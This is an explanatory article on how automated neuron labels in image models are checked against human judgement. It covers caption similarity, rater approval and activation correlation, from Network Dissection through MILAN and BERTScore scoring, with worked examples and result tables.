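# Agreement between automated and human labels for neurons in vision models

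## What a neuron label is, and three ways to compare it with people

A neuron label is a short description of what a single neuron in an artificial neural network responds to. It may be one word, such as "dog", or a phrase, such as "splashes of water". Labelling neurons is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network by working out what its parts do. Researchers once wrote labels by hand, studying one neuron at a time, which gave good results but took enormous effort. An image model can have tens of thousands of neurons, so software now writes most of the labels, and researchers have to check how good those labels are.

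A few neurons have a known correct label. The last layer of an image classifier has one neuron per category, so the correct label for the sea lion neuron is "sea lion". Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, scored their labelling software on these neurons. Neurons in the hidden layers have no assigned category. Training determines what they respond to, and there is no record of what that is, so researchers usually rely on human judgement instead.

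It matters whether automated labels can replace human ones, because people act on the labels. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, used automated labels to look for face-sensitive neurons in models trained on photographs with blurred faces. They also used the labels to find neurons that responded to misleading text in the pictures, and deleted those neurons to make a classifier more robust. With wrong labels, they would have picked out the wrong neurons in both cases.

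### Neurons and their top-activating images

An image model represents a picture as a grid of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. In a convolutional network, a layer has many small filters. Each filter slides across the layer's input and produces a number at every position, which is high where the local pattern matches the filter. These numbers form a grid called a channel, and "neuron" in this literature usually means the whole channel. Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and process them together. A neuron there is usually one of the numbers computed inside a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each patch separately. "Unit" is a looser synonym, which Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) apply in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* to anything in the network that yields a single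 number for a given input.

That number is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" on an image when its activation is high. To see what a neuron fires on, researchers take a large set of pictures, often the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet (a standard collection of photographs sorted into categories), and run them through the network. If the neuron is a channel, they reduce its grid of numbers to one, for instance by averaging. Then they sort the images by activation and keep the top few.

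Hernandez and colleagues kept 15 images per neuron and masked each one to show only the regions where the activation exceeds the neuron's 99th percentile. Without the mask, a viewer would probably write "dog" for a photograph of a dog on a lawn, even if the image ranked high because of the grass.

Fifteen images make up 0.03 percent of a set of 50,000. They show what activates the neuron most strongly, but give no information about the thousands of images that activate it weakly or not at all.

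Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some subtle feature, Olah and colleagues optimised artificial images to excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common element. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic and explain them by superposition, in which the network spreads a feature across many neurons, presumably because it has more features than neurons. The same network also has neurons that respond to a single kind of thing, such as one that fires on dog heads seen from any angle.

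Polysemantic neurons are hard to describe with a single label. Hernandez and colleagues show a neuron that fires on dog faces and cupcakes, but their software's label left out the cupcakes. Two people labeling such a neuron could each correctly name one of the things it fires on and still disagree. Some methods therefore allow compound labels, such as "cat OR dog" or a weighted sum of several concepts, but most produce one short description.

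### How software writes a label

Captioning methods describe the images that activate a neuron most. MILAN, the system of Hernandez and colleagues, is a captioning model trained on descriptions that people wrote for other neurons' images. It favors captions that are much more likely for these images than for neurons in general, which discourages vague phrases. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced Describe-and-Dissect, which needs no training of its own. An existing captioning model describes each top image separately, and a language model condenses the captions into five candidate labels. An image generator then makes ten pictures for each candidate, and the method chooses a label mainly by how strongly its pictures activate the neuron.

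CLIP-based methods choose a label from a list. CLIP is a model trained on pairs of pictures and captions that can score how well any picture matches any piece of text; SigLIP is a later model of the same type. In CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng first score how well every image in a set matches every entry in a word list, by default the 20,000 most common English words. They then record the neuron's activation on every image. The label is the word whose pattern of scores across the images most resembles the neuron's pattern of activations. The method labels all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, in four minutes, but it can't produce a label that is missing from the list.

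In agentic methods, a language model investigates the neuron by running experiments. Most of these methods are based on MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, 2024). The agent can fetch the neuron's top images, generate new pictures from a text prompt, edit existing ones and read off the activation each time. It forms a guess, writes code to test it and revises the guess based on the results. A person might do the same. If the neuron seems to respond to dogs in bow ties, they could remove the bow tie and see whether the activation changes. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor with newer models and more freedom in how it writes experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) still relies on a MAIA-style agent, which is prompted to conclude after 25 rounds. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen,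 Yan and colleagues (2025) spent about $65 to have MAIA label 100 neurons of ResNet-50, including repeat runs for some neurons that got no label the first time.

### Three meanings of agreement

Researchers have reported "agreement with humans" for all three families, but the phrase has covered three different measurements.

One way to compare automated labels with human ones is caption similarity. Annotators, who never see the automated label, look at a neuron's top-activating images and write down what the images have in common. A program then compares the automated label with this reference caption. Hernandez and colleagues, who collected such captions in bulk to train and test MILAN, used BERTScore, which matches words in the two texts by how close they are in a language model's embedding space (a numerical map that places words of similar meaning near one another). "Puppy" therefore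 gets partial credit when the reference caption says "dog".

To measure approval, raters see the finished label beside the top-activating images and judge how well it fits, often on a scale from 1 to 5, or they choose the best of several competing labels. Bai and colleagues evaluated Describe-and-Dissect this way. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng say that judging a label against highly activating inputs is perhaps the most common evaluation. The simplest score is the share of the top images that the label describes.

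The third measurement is activation correlation, and here people give no opinion about the neuron. Raters get a label and a batch of pictures from the whole image set, and they mark the pictures in which the named thing appears. Their marks give each image *i* a value *c<sub>i</sub>* for concept presence, 1 for present and 0 for absent (or something in between when raters differ). The network supplies the activation *a<sub>i</sub>* for the same image. The score is the Pearson correlation of the two over all *N* images:

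$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. A score of 1 means that activation rises and falls exactly with the presence of the named thing, and 0 means that the two have no linear relation.

This version comes closest to what a label is supposed to be. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng say an explanation should be a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation, so a good label should tell a reader which images excite the neuron and which don't. The obstacle is cost, which Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, put at about $600 to mark all 50,000 images for a single label.

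### A dog neuron with the label "animal"

The three measurements can differ widely, as an invented example shows. In a set of 10,000 images, 2,000 show animals, and 100 of those show dogs. A neuron fires at full strength on the 100 dog images and stays at zero on the rest. Labelling software labels it "animal".

Approval is high because all fifteen top images show dogs, and the label "animal" fits each one. A strict rater might mark the label down for vagueness, but that would be a guess, since a neuron that responds to all animals could have the same fifteen top images if it responded most strongly to dogs. The rater never sees the 1,900 pictures of cats, horses and birds for which this neuron's activation is zero.

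Caption similarity depends on what the annotator wrote. If the reference caption is "dogs", the label "animal" gets partial credit and "dog" scores higher. If the annotator wrote "animals", which also accurately describes the fifteen pictures, "animal" scores higher than "dog", even though "dog" is the correct label.

The correlation between the neuron's activation and the label "animal" is about 0.20, compared with exactly 1 for "dog". The neuron fires on 0.01 of the images, animals appear in 0.20 of them, and both happen together in 0.01. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 of the images, so the excess is 0.008. Because every value is 0 or 1, the standard deviations are √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0995 for the activation and √(0.20 × 0.80) = 0.4 for the label. Dividing 0.008 by their product gives about 0.20. Someone who trusted the label "animal" would expect the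 neuron to fire on 2,000 images and would be wrong about 1,900 of them.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng give a similar six-picture example, in which a neuron fires on pets and the label "animal" fits as many of its top images as "pet" does.

Labels can also be too narrow. Suppose that 20 of the 100 dogs are poodles and that the neuron fires slightly more strongly on poodles than on other breeds. The top fifteen images are then all poodles. Annotators write "poodles" and raters approve of "poodle", since they see no other breed. The correlation for "poodle" is about 0.45, because the label misses 80 of the 100 images that activate the neuron.

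| Label | Images that show it | Top 15 that fit | Correlation with activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 100 | 15 | 1.00 |
| animal | 2,000 | 15 | 0.20 |
| poodle (if poodles fill the top 15) | 20 | 15 | 0.45 |

Real neurons activate to varying degrees, and people make mistakes when they mark pictures, so even an excellent label scores below 1. Scores are also lower for polysemantic neurons, because a label that perfectly names one of a neuron's meanings still misses the images that belong to the others.

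### Where the people come from

Most of the people in these studies worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon launched in late 2005 as an online marketplace for very small jobs. "Requesters" posted tasks, and workers anywhere could do them for a few cents each. More than 500,000 workers signed up. Amazon promoted the service for work that people did better than computers and that would otherwise take a large temporary staff.

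Neuron studies fit that description well, because each judgement takes seconds and needs no training, and a study may need hundreds of thousands of them. In *Beyond Top Activations*, each task showed a worker a label and 15 images. The worker earned $0.05, an estimated $12 an hour at roughly 15 seconds per task, and Amazon received another $0.01. The whole study collected 540,000 image judgements for $2,160.

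The price reflects low pay across the platform. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), who relied on the platform for a full-time living, describes the work as typically underpaid, though a handful of institutions followed fair-pay guidelines.

Cheap judgements also vary in quality, so researchers screened the workers. Hernandez and colleagues required workers to have at least 100 approved tasks and an acceptance rate of 95 percent, and to pass a short test. *Beyond Top Activations* required 10,000 approved tasks and a rate above 98 percent, and still reports frequent errors. Screening also can't give workers the expertise that some labels require, such as telling a spaniel from a setter. *Beyond Top Activations* warns that crowdsourced scores may favour simple labels for this reason.

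Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026. Researchers can no longer repeat the earlier studies on the platform they used, and will have to recruit annotators and raters for new studies elsewhere.

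## 2015 to 2020: people name the units and software is checked against them

Crowdsourced naming of neurons goes back to *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), which was presented at a conference in 2015. The researchers studied two image classifiers with the same architecture. One had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, the other into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. They asked whether the scene classifier had also learned to detect objects, although its training labels named only scenes.

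To find which part of each top-activating image mattered, they made about 5,000 copies of the image, each with a small patch covering a different spot, and ran the copies through the network. If a patch changed the neuron's activation a lot, the neuron was responding to what the patch covered. They used these measurements to cut each image down to the region the neuron responded to.

Each worker on Mechanical Turk then looked at 60 of these cut-down images for one neuron and described what the images had in common in their own word or phrase. The worker also marked the images that did not fit and assigned the phrase to one of six types, which ranged from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. To guard against careless work, the researchers planted three images with strongly negative scores, and workers could not submit the task without marking all three as not fitting.

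A neuron's precision was the share of its images that fitted the worker's label. If a worker wrote "lamp" and 50 of the 60 images fitted, the neuron had a precision of 83 percent. About 60 percent of the neurons in each layer scored above 75 percent, and Zhou and colleagues counted concept types only among those. Early layers responded mostly to colours and simple elements, and later layers to objects and scenes. Of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional stage of the scene classifier, 15 detected buildings, six each detected a particular type of lamp, and 115 did not detect objects.

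Precision depends on the worker's choice of words as well as on the neuron. Someone who sees 40 lamps and 20 chairs can write "lamp" and give the neuron 67 percent, or write "furniture" and give it 100. Precision also covers only the top 60 images. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs...?*, looked beyond those images by recording activations in AlexNet, an early image classifier, on 721,536 photographs. They approximated precision by the share of the top 60 images that came from one ImageNet category. Even the most selective neurons missed many images of their category, fired on many images from other categories, or both. The test is strict, since ImageNet has separate categories for many dog breeds and a neuron for dogs in general would fail on every breed. Still, the results show that high precision on the top 60 images implies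 little about the rest.

### How Network Dissection assigns a label

Asking people about every neuron was impractical for larger networks. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead used images whose pixels people had labeled, so software could compare any number of neurons with those labels.

The Broden image set merges five existing collections and covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Texture and scene labels apply to the whole image.

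The method runs every Broden image through the network and records the neuron's activation at each position. It sets a threshold that only the highest 0.5 percent of those activations exceed, then enlarges each activation map to the size of the picture and keeps the area above the threshold. This gives a mask *M<sub>k</sub>(x)* for neuron *k* on image *x*. If *L<sub>c</sub>(x)* is the area labelled with concept *c*, the score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

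$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator is the number of pixels in both areas, and the denominator is the number in at least one. The sums exclude images with no labels of the relevant category, so an image without texture labels can't lower a texture's IoU. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the neuron's label, and the neuron counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

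Suppose the neuron's mask covers 5,000 pixels across all the images. Lamps cover 4,000 pixels, 1,500 of them inside the mask, so the IoU for "lamp" is 1,500 / (5,000 + 4,000 − 1,500) = 0.20. Beds cover 60,000 pixels, 2,500 of them inside the mask, so the IoU for "bed" is 2,500 / (5,000 + 60,000 − 2,500) = 0.04. The neuron gets the label "lamp", even though more of its mask lies on beds, because the mask covers very few of the bed pixels.

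Unlike precision, IoU therefore penalises a label for being too broad. If IoU is computed over whole images instead of pixels for the dog neuron in the earlier example, "dog" scores 1 and "animal" scores 100 / 2,000 = 0.05. A score of 0.05 is still above the cut-off, so the neuron would count as an animal detector if the vocabulary had no entry for dogs.

The cut-off is less lenient than it looks because the fixed size of the mask limits how high common concepts can score. A colour that fills a tenth of all pixels can't score above 0.05, even if the whole mask falls on it. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors in each network but not how the networks ranked.

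### Raters judge human and automated labels

Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human labels for the same neurons, which they took from the 2015 work on the scene classifier. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, describes the procedure. Three annotators had each written a phrase for a neuron and stated how confident they were. The researchers kept the most common phrase or, if all three differed, the one from the most confident annotator. A neuron counted as interpretable only if raters then judged its phrase valid.

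For those neurons, a second group of raters saw 15 top-activating images with the active regions highlighted and voted yes or no on whether a phrase described most of them. Human and automated phrases came in random order, and the raters did not know which were which.

| Layer | Interpretable neurons | Human label accepted | Automated label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
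| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The human column makes this an early comparison against a noise ceiling, the highest score a perfect label could reach when the human answers are imperfect. In the last layer, raters rejected 9 percent of the human labels, although other raters had already approved them, so 71 percent is better compared with 91 percent than with 100. The gap is much wider in the first layer. Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden, whose colours and textures matched good interpretations for only a minority of the neurons there.

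Software can sometimes find a better phrase than a person did, so the acceptance rate for human labels is not a strict ceiling for automated ones. Zhou and colleagues split the results by type of concept. On the 21 scene neurons of the last layer, raters accepted 86 percent of the automated labels and 81 percent of the human ones. On the 23 texture neurons, they accepted 39 percent of the automated labels and 96 percent of the human ones. These groups are so small that a few neurons can change the percentages a lot.

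The selection of neurons also favours the human labels, because each of those in the table had already passed one vote and none of the automated labels had. The table excludes 494 of the 1,376 neurons across the five layers because people found no phrase for them that raters would accept. Some of these neurons may be polysemantic, and others may respond to something hard to put into words. The software may have labelled some of them correctly, but the table omits those labels. In the last layer, the software's acceptance rate over all neurons would be 54 percent if its labels for the 62 excluded neurons were all wrong, and 78 percent if they were all right.

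In some disagreements, neither label is clearly better because both could describe the same pictures. Annotators labelled one neuron "windows" where the software chose "chequered", and another "horizontal lines" where it chose "crosswalk".

### Twenty images against a thousand

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, repeated the comparison on a network that generates pictures of living rooms. Generated pictures have no human annotations, so they used a second network, a segmentation model, to assign concepts to pixels. They also collected 3,728 human labels for 512 neurons, five to nine per neuron.

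At least half of the annotators gave the same word for only 201 of the neurons. The software labeled 154 of those confidently, and 104 of its labels matched the human word. Most of the others differed slightly in specificity, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "painting" for "picture". When new raters judged the labels, most of them accepted 149 of the software's 154 and all 201 human labels. Agreement on the 154 neurons was therefore about two thirds when measured by exact wording and about 97 percent when measured by raters' approval of the software's labels.

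Raters accepted 149 of the software's labels and rejected five. Annotators had looked at 20 top-activating images, while the software had used 1,000. For one neuron, the top images mostly highlighted sofas, so annotators wrote "sofa". Over the larger sample the neuron fired mostly on ceilings, so the software labelled it "ceiling", which raters marked as inaccurate. "Ceiling" is probably the better label, so treating the human label as correct would wrongly penalise the software.

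Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, also applied the segmentation model to a scene classifier, with 1,825 concepts. The segmentation model is a rough substitute for human outlines. Its mean IoU is 23.4 percent on objects and 28.8 percent on parts, so a poor match can result from segmentation errors rather than from the neuron. The main text reports no new human ratings of the labels and relies on other checks.

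One of these concerned a neuron that the method had labelled "airplane", with an IoU of 0.09. On ImageNet, a threshold on its activation separated the two airplane categories from the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent, against 50 percent for guessing. Gale and colleagues also tested neurons that Network Dissection had classed as object detectors, and found poor hit rates and high false-alarm rates. Both results can be true when the object is rare, though they seem to conflict. If the error rate is the same for airplanes and other images, the neuron's activation exceeds the threshold on about 86 percent of airplane images and 14 percent of all others. With two airplane categories in 1,000, roughly one in 85 of the images above the threshold would show an airplane.

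Bau and colleagues also tested neurons by switching them off. Removing the four most important neurons for "ski resort", which had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut the accuracy of telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5 percent, close to chance, and barely changed accuracy over all scenes. These neurons clearly matter to the classifier, and their labels are plausible for a ski resort. But the drop is weak evidence that the labels are right, because it would have been just as large under any other labels.

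### What a fixed vocabulary leaves out

Network Dissection can only assign concepts in its vocabulary. *GAN Dissection* describes a neuron that consistently fired on letterboxing, the white bars at the top and bottom of some pictures. The neuron had no confident label because the segmentation model had no category for such shapes. A neuron like this scores as uninterpretable even though a person could name it at a glance.

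In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) joined concepts from the same vocabulary with AND, OR and NOT to form more expressive labels. There are too many possible formulas to test them all, so they used beam search. The program starts with single concepts, then repeatedly extends the ten best formulas by one concept and keeps the ten with the highest IoU.

Mu and Andreas applied the method to 512 neurons of a scene classifier. Single concepts reached a mean IoU of 0.059, and formulas of up to ten concepts reached 0.099. Some increase was inevitable because the longer formulas include the short ones as a special case, but individual examples show a real gain. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula that includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields scored 0.17. The method labelled another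 neuron "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". To test this label, Mu and Andreas turned the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, and the classifier changed its prediction to "grotto".

People played a smaller part in this study. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons with their formulas and judged that 69 percent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31 percent fired for at least some unrelated things. They report no crowd ratings to compare with the 71 percent acceptance rate in Network Dissection. Raters might have struggled to judge a formula of ten terms.

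In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out that the formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations, and they extend the method to several activation ranges. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that beam search may miss the best formula and proposes a search that always finds it.

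Neither change adds concepts that are missing from Broden. For one neuron, the best short formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", three things with no obvious connection. Mu and Andreas looked at the images and saw that the neuron detected vertical rails, which Broden doesn't annotate. An annotator with a blank text box could have written "vertical rails", and from 2022 captioning methods could also produce phrases of that kind.

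## 2022: human captions become training data and yardstick

To learn to describe neurons in free phrases, software needed examples written by people. Existing caption collections were little help, because each caption describes the whole scene in one photograph. A neuron label has to describe what parts of many photographs have in common, including details such as an edge or a colour that a photo caption would rarely mention. Hernandez and colleagues therefore collected their own captions to build MILAN, and published them as the MILANNOTATIONS dataset. In each experiment, they trained the software on some of the captions and held back others as references for scoring it.

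### What the annotators saw and wrote

MILANNOTATIONS covers 20,272 neurons in seven networks. Four are image classifiers: AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet152, with separate versions of each trained on ImageNet and on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. Two are versions of BigGAN, an image generator, with one trained on each of these datasets. The last is DINO, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet pictures without their category labels. MILANNOTATIONS includes the first 100 neurons from each of DINO's 12 MLP layers.

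Three Mechanical Turk workers captioned each of about 20,300 neurons, producing about 60,800 captions. The project page of *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* lists 17,000 neurons and nearly 60,000 captions, but three captions for each of 17,000 neurons would total only 51,000, so the larger neuron count fits better.

Each worker saw a neuron's 15 top-activating images with the active regions highlighted, and read this instruction: "In one sentence, summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions in the images." Workers also read that the regions might show one thing or several. Elsewhere, Hernandez and colleagues describe the task as stating what the regions have in common, which is slightly different. If ten regions show snakes and five show chains, a summary of everything is "snakes and chains", while the common feature might be "long, thin objects".

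For one neuron in ResNet152, one annotator wrote "chains, poles and animals", another "long, thin objects" and a third "brown snakes". All three may be fair descriptions of the same 15 images, but they lead to different predictions about the rest of the image set. For example, the neuron should fire on a pencil if it detects long, thin objects, but not if it detects only brown snakes. The three captions share no words, so a generated caption that matched one exactly would have no words in common with the other two.

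Workers took about 30 seconds per caption and earned $0.08 for each, or $9.60 an hour. At that rate, the whole dataset cost roughly $4,900 in wages. To qualify, workers had to pick the best description for each of two neurons the researchers had hand-picked from VGG-16, a classifier outside the dataset. The test filters out people who click at random, but recognising a good caption is easier than writing one. Hernandez and colleagues concede that the captions may be noisy.

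The captions carry information about the neurons, since their share of adjectives changes with depth in a way that workers who ignored the pictures would not have produced. In the ImageNet version of AlexNet, adjectives make up 24 percent of the words for the first layer and 10 percent for the fifth, as one would expect if early neurons respond to colours and textures and later ones to objects. BigGAN turns an abstract code into a picture, so its last layers are closest to the image. Its share of adjectives rises with depth, from 8 to 23 percent in the ImageNet version.

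### How MILAN writes a label

MILAN searches for the caption that best fits a neuron's set of 15 masked images. It uses a captioner and a language model, both trained on MILANNOTATIONS.

The captioner estimates *p(d | E)*, the probability that a person would describe the images in *E* with the caption *d*. It first runs each image through ResNet101, a ready-made classifier, and collects features from five depths, which capture both low-level detail such as colour and information about objects. It uses the neuron's mask to select the features of the active region and combines them into one vector, or list of numbers, per image. An LSTM, a type of network that can produce text, then writes the caption one word at a time. It reweights the 15 vectors before each word, so it can draw on the snakes for one word and the chains for another. The design adapts Show, Attend and Tell, a 2015 model that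 captions single photographs.

The language model estimates *p(d)*, the probability that a person would use the caption *d* regardless of the neuron. It is another LSTM, trained only on the text of the captions.

To favour specific captions over vague ones, MILAN ranks them by a weighted form of pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{wpmi}(d)=\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d)$$

The first term is high when *d* suits these images, and the second lowers the score of captions that people use for all kinds of images. With λ = 1, the formula would measure how much more likely the images make a caption. That setting tends to produce clumsy phrases because it penalizes common words such as "the", so Hernandez and colleagues set λ to 0.2.

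Suppose the captioner gives "colourful objects" a probability of 2 percent for these images and "splashes of water" 1 percent, and that "colourful objects" is 1,000 times as common among captions in general. Being rarer raises the relative score of "splashes of water" by a factor of 1,000<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 4. This outweighs the twofold difference in probability, so MILAN would choose "splashes of water".

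MILAN finds candidate captions with beam search, which Mu and Andreas had used for formulas. The captioner extends captions word by word, up to 15 words, and keeps the 50 most probable at each step. MILAN then ranks the final 50 by the formula above, so it can choose a specific caption only if the captioner kept it.

### BERTScore, raw and rescaled

To score a label, a program has to measure how close the label is to what the annotators wrote. Counting shared words works badly. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU, a standard measure that counts shared word sequences, rates "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", even though only the sentence about imported cars means the same as the reference.

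BERTScore splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a language model to turn each token into a vector. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets one vector in a text about rivers and another in a text about money. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. BERTScore then matches every token in the reference *x* with the most similar token in the candidate label *x̂*, and every token in the label with the most similar one in the reference:

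$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,s(x_i,\hat{x}_j),\qquad P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\,s(x_i,\hat{x}_j),\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here *m* and *n* are the numbers of tokens in the reference and in the label, and *s* is the cosine similarity of two tokens. Recall (*R*) is high when the label covers everything in the reference. Precision (*P*) is high when everything in the label has a counterpart in the reference. Papers on neuron labels report *F*, usually called F1, which combines the two.

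MILAN's label for the neuron that fires on dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. Suppose the reference is "dog faces and cupcakes" and the label is "dog faces". If a word has a similarity of 0.9 with itself in the other text, and the best match for both "and" and "cupcakes" is 0.3, then precision is 0.9, recall is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.6, and *F* is 0.72. The label omits half of what the neuron responds to, and the missing "and" lowers the score as much as the missing "cupcakes". Zhang and colleagues' optional weighting, which makes rare words count for more, would reduce the problem.

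The similarity of 0.3 in this example is unrealistically low for raw scores, because language models tend to give even unrelated words fairly similar vectors. With RoBERTa-large, the usual language model for English, raw scores often lie between 0.85 and 0.95, as Zhang, Kishore and Wu note in *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*. They therefore introduced a rescaled version,

$$\hat{F}=\frac{F-b}{1-b}$$

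where the baseline *b* is the average score of a very large number of randomly paired sentences. Texts no more alike than two random sentences now score about 0, and identical texts still score 1. The ranking of labels stays the same.

In an example on the page for the software package *bert-score 0.3.13*, the same texts score 0.959 raw and 0.759 rescaled, which puts *b* at about 0.831. A raw score of 0.85 therefore becomes (0.85 − 0.831) / (1 − 0.831) ≈ 0.11 after rescaling, while a rescaled 0.30 corresponds to a raw 0.88. This means that a raw 0.85 in one paper is slightly worse than a rescaled 0.30 in another, even though the number is much larger.

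The scores that Hernandez and colleagues report range from 0.01 to 0.52, so they are almost certainly rescaled. Even after rescaling, a score of zero is hard to interpret for neuron labels. The baseline comes from random web sentences, and two short phrases about pictures may well resemble each other more than two web sentences do, even when they describe unrelated neurons. The average score of a caption taken from another neuron would be a more informative zero point. This matters in practice because assigning the same fixed word to every neuron later outscored every labelling method on this dataset.

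Each neuron has three reference captions, so the score also depends on how one combines them. The BERTScore software returns the score for the closest reference, according to release notes reproduced by PyUp, a site that tracks software packages. Under that rule, the label "brown snakes" would get the maximum score for the ResNet152 neuron, while averaging over the three captions would give it a much lower one.

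### Results on networks left out of training

In the main test, Hernandez and colleagues held out each of the four classifiers in turn, trained MILAN on the other six networks, and had it label the held-out classifier's neurons. For comparison, they ran Network Dissection, Mu and Andreas's Compositional Explanations, and MILAN's captioner alone, without the penalty on common captions.

| Network left out | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioner alone | MILAN |
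|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

MILAN scores highest on every network, but it had an advantage over the two older methods. It was trained on captions from workers who answered the same question on the same form, so it learned their phrasing as well as their judgement. Network Dissection produces single words, and Compositional Explanations produces logical formulas that no annotator would write. Mu and Andreas had shown that these formulas match a neuron's active regions better than single concepts do, so wording probably explains much of Compositional Explanations' near-zero score. Hernandez and colleagues also cite vocabulary as a reason, since the version of Network Dissection they ran used several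 segmentation models and covered more concepts.

The captioner alone is a fairer baseline because it was trained on the same captions. MILAN scores about 0.05 higher on average, though only 0.01 higher on the Places365 version of ResNet152. The penalty on common captions therefore seems to help modestly.

Scores of 0.31 to 0.38 are low for texts that are supposed to mean the same thing. In *TxSum* (2025), two annotators independently described transfers of cryptocurrency tokens, and their texts scored 0.91 to 0.98 against each other after rescaling. Those annotators filled in fixed fields, such as the intent of a transfer, which left them less room to differ than describing 15 image regions does. In MILANNOTATIONS, different people's captions for the same neuron scored only 0.17 to 0.27 against each other, so a score near 1 was not attainable.

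The network left out of training always closely resembled at least one of the other six. For instance, when MILAN was tested on AlexNet trained on ImageNet, its training data included captions for AlexNet trained on Places365. Hernandez and colleagues therefore also tried stricter splits, shown in the lower half of the next table. The upper half shows an easier test, in which MILAN trained on 90 percent of a network's neurons and labelled the remaining 10 percent.

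| Trained on | Tested on | Neurons tested | Score | Different words in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | same network | 115 | 0.39 | 100 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | same network | 137 | 0.47 | 46 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | same network | 390 | 0.35 | 121 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | same network | 390 | 0.28 | 376 |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | same network | 374 | 0.49 | 112 |
| BigGAN, Places365 | same network | 499 | 0.52 | 245 |
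| AlexNet | ResNet152 | 7,808 | 0.28 | 326 |
| ResNet152 | AlexNet | 2,528 | 0.35 | 275 |
| convolutional networks | vision transformer | 1,200 | 0.34 | 200 |
| ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | 10,272 | 0.30 | 271 |
| Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | 8,800 | 0.33 | 309 |
| classifiers | BigGAN | 8,736 | 0.34 | 202 |
| BigGAN | classifiers | 10,336 | 0.27 | 336 |

MILAN scored 0.34 on the vision transformer without training on captions of transformer neurons, about the same as when it transferred between AlexNet and ResNet152. It transferred better from classifiers to BigGAN than the reverse. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that MILAN labels transformer neurons correctly as often as convolutional ones. The scores don't quite support that wording, because an average similarity of 0.34 could mean that a third of the labels are excellent and the rest useless, or that all are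 mediocre.

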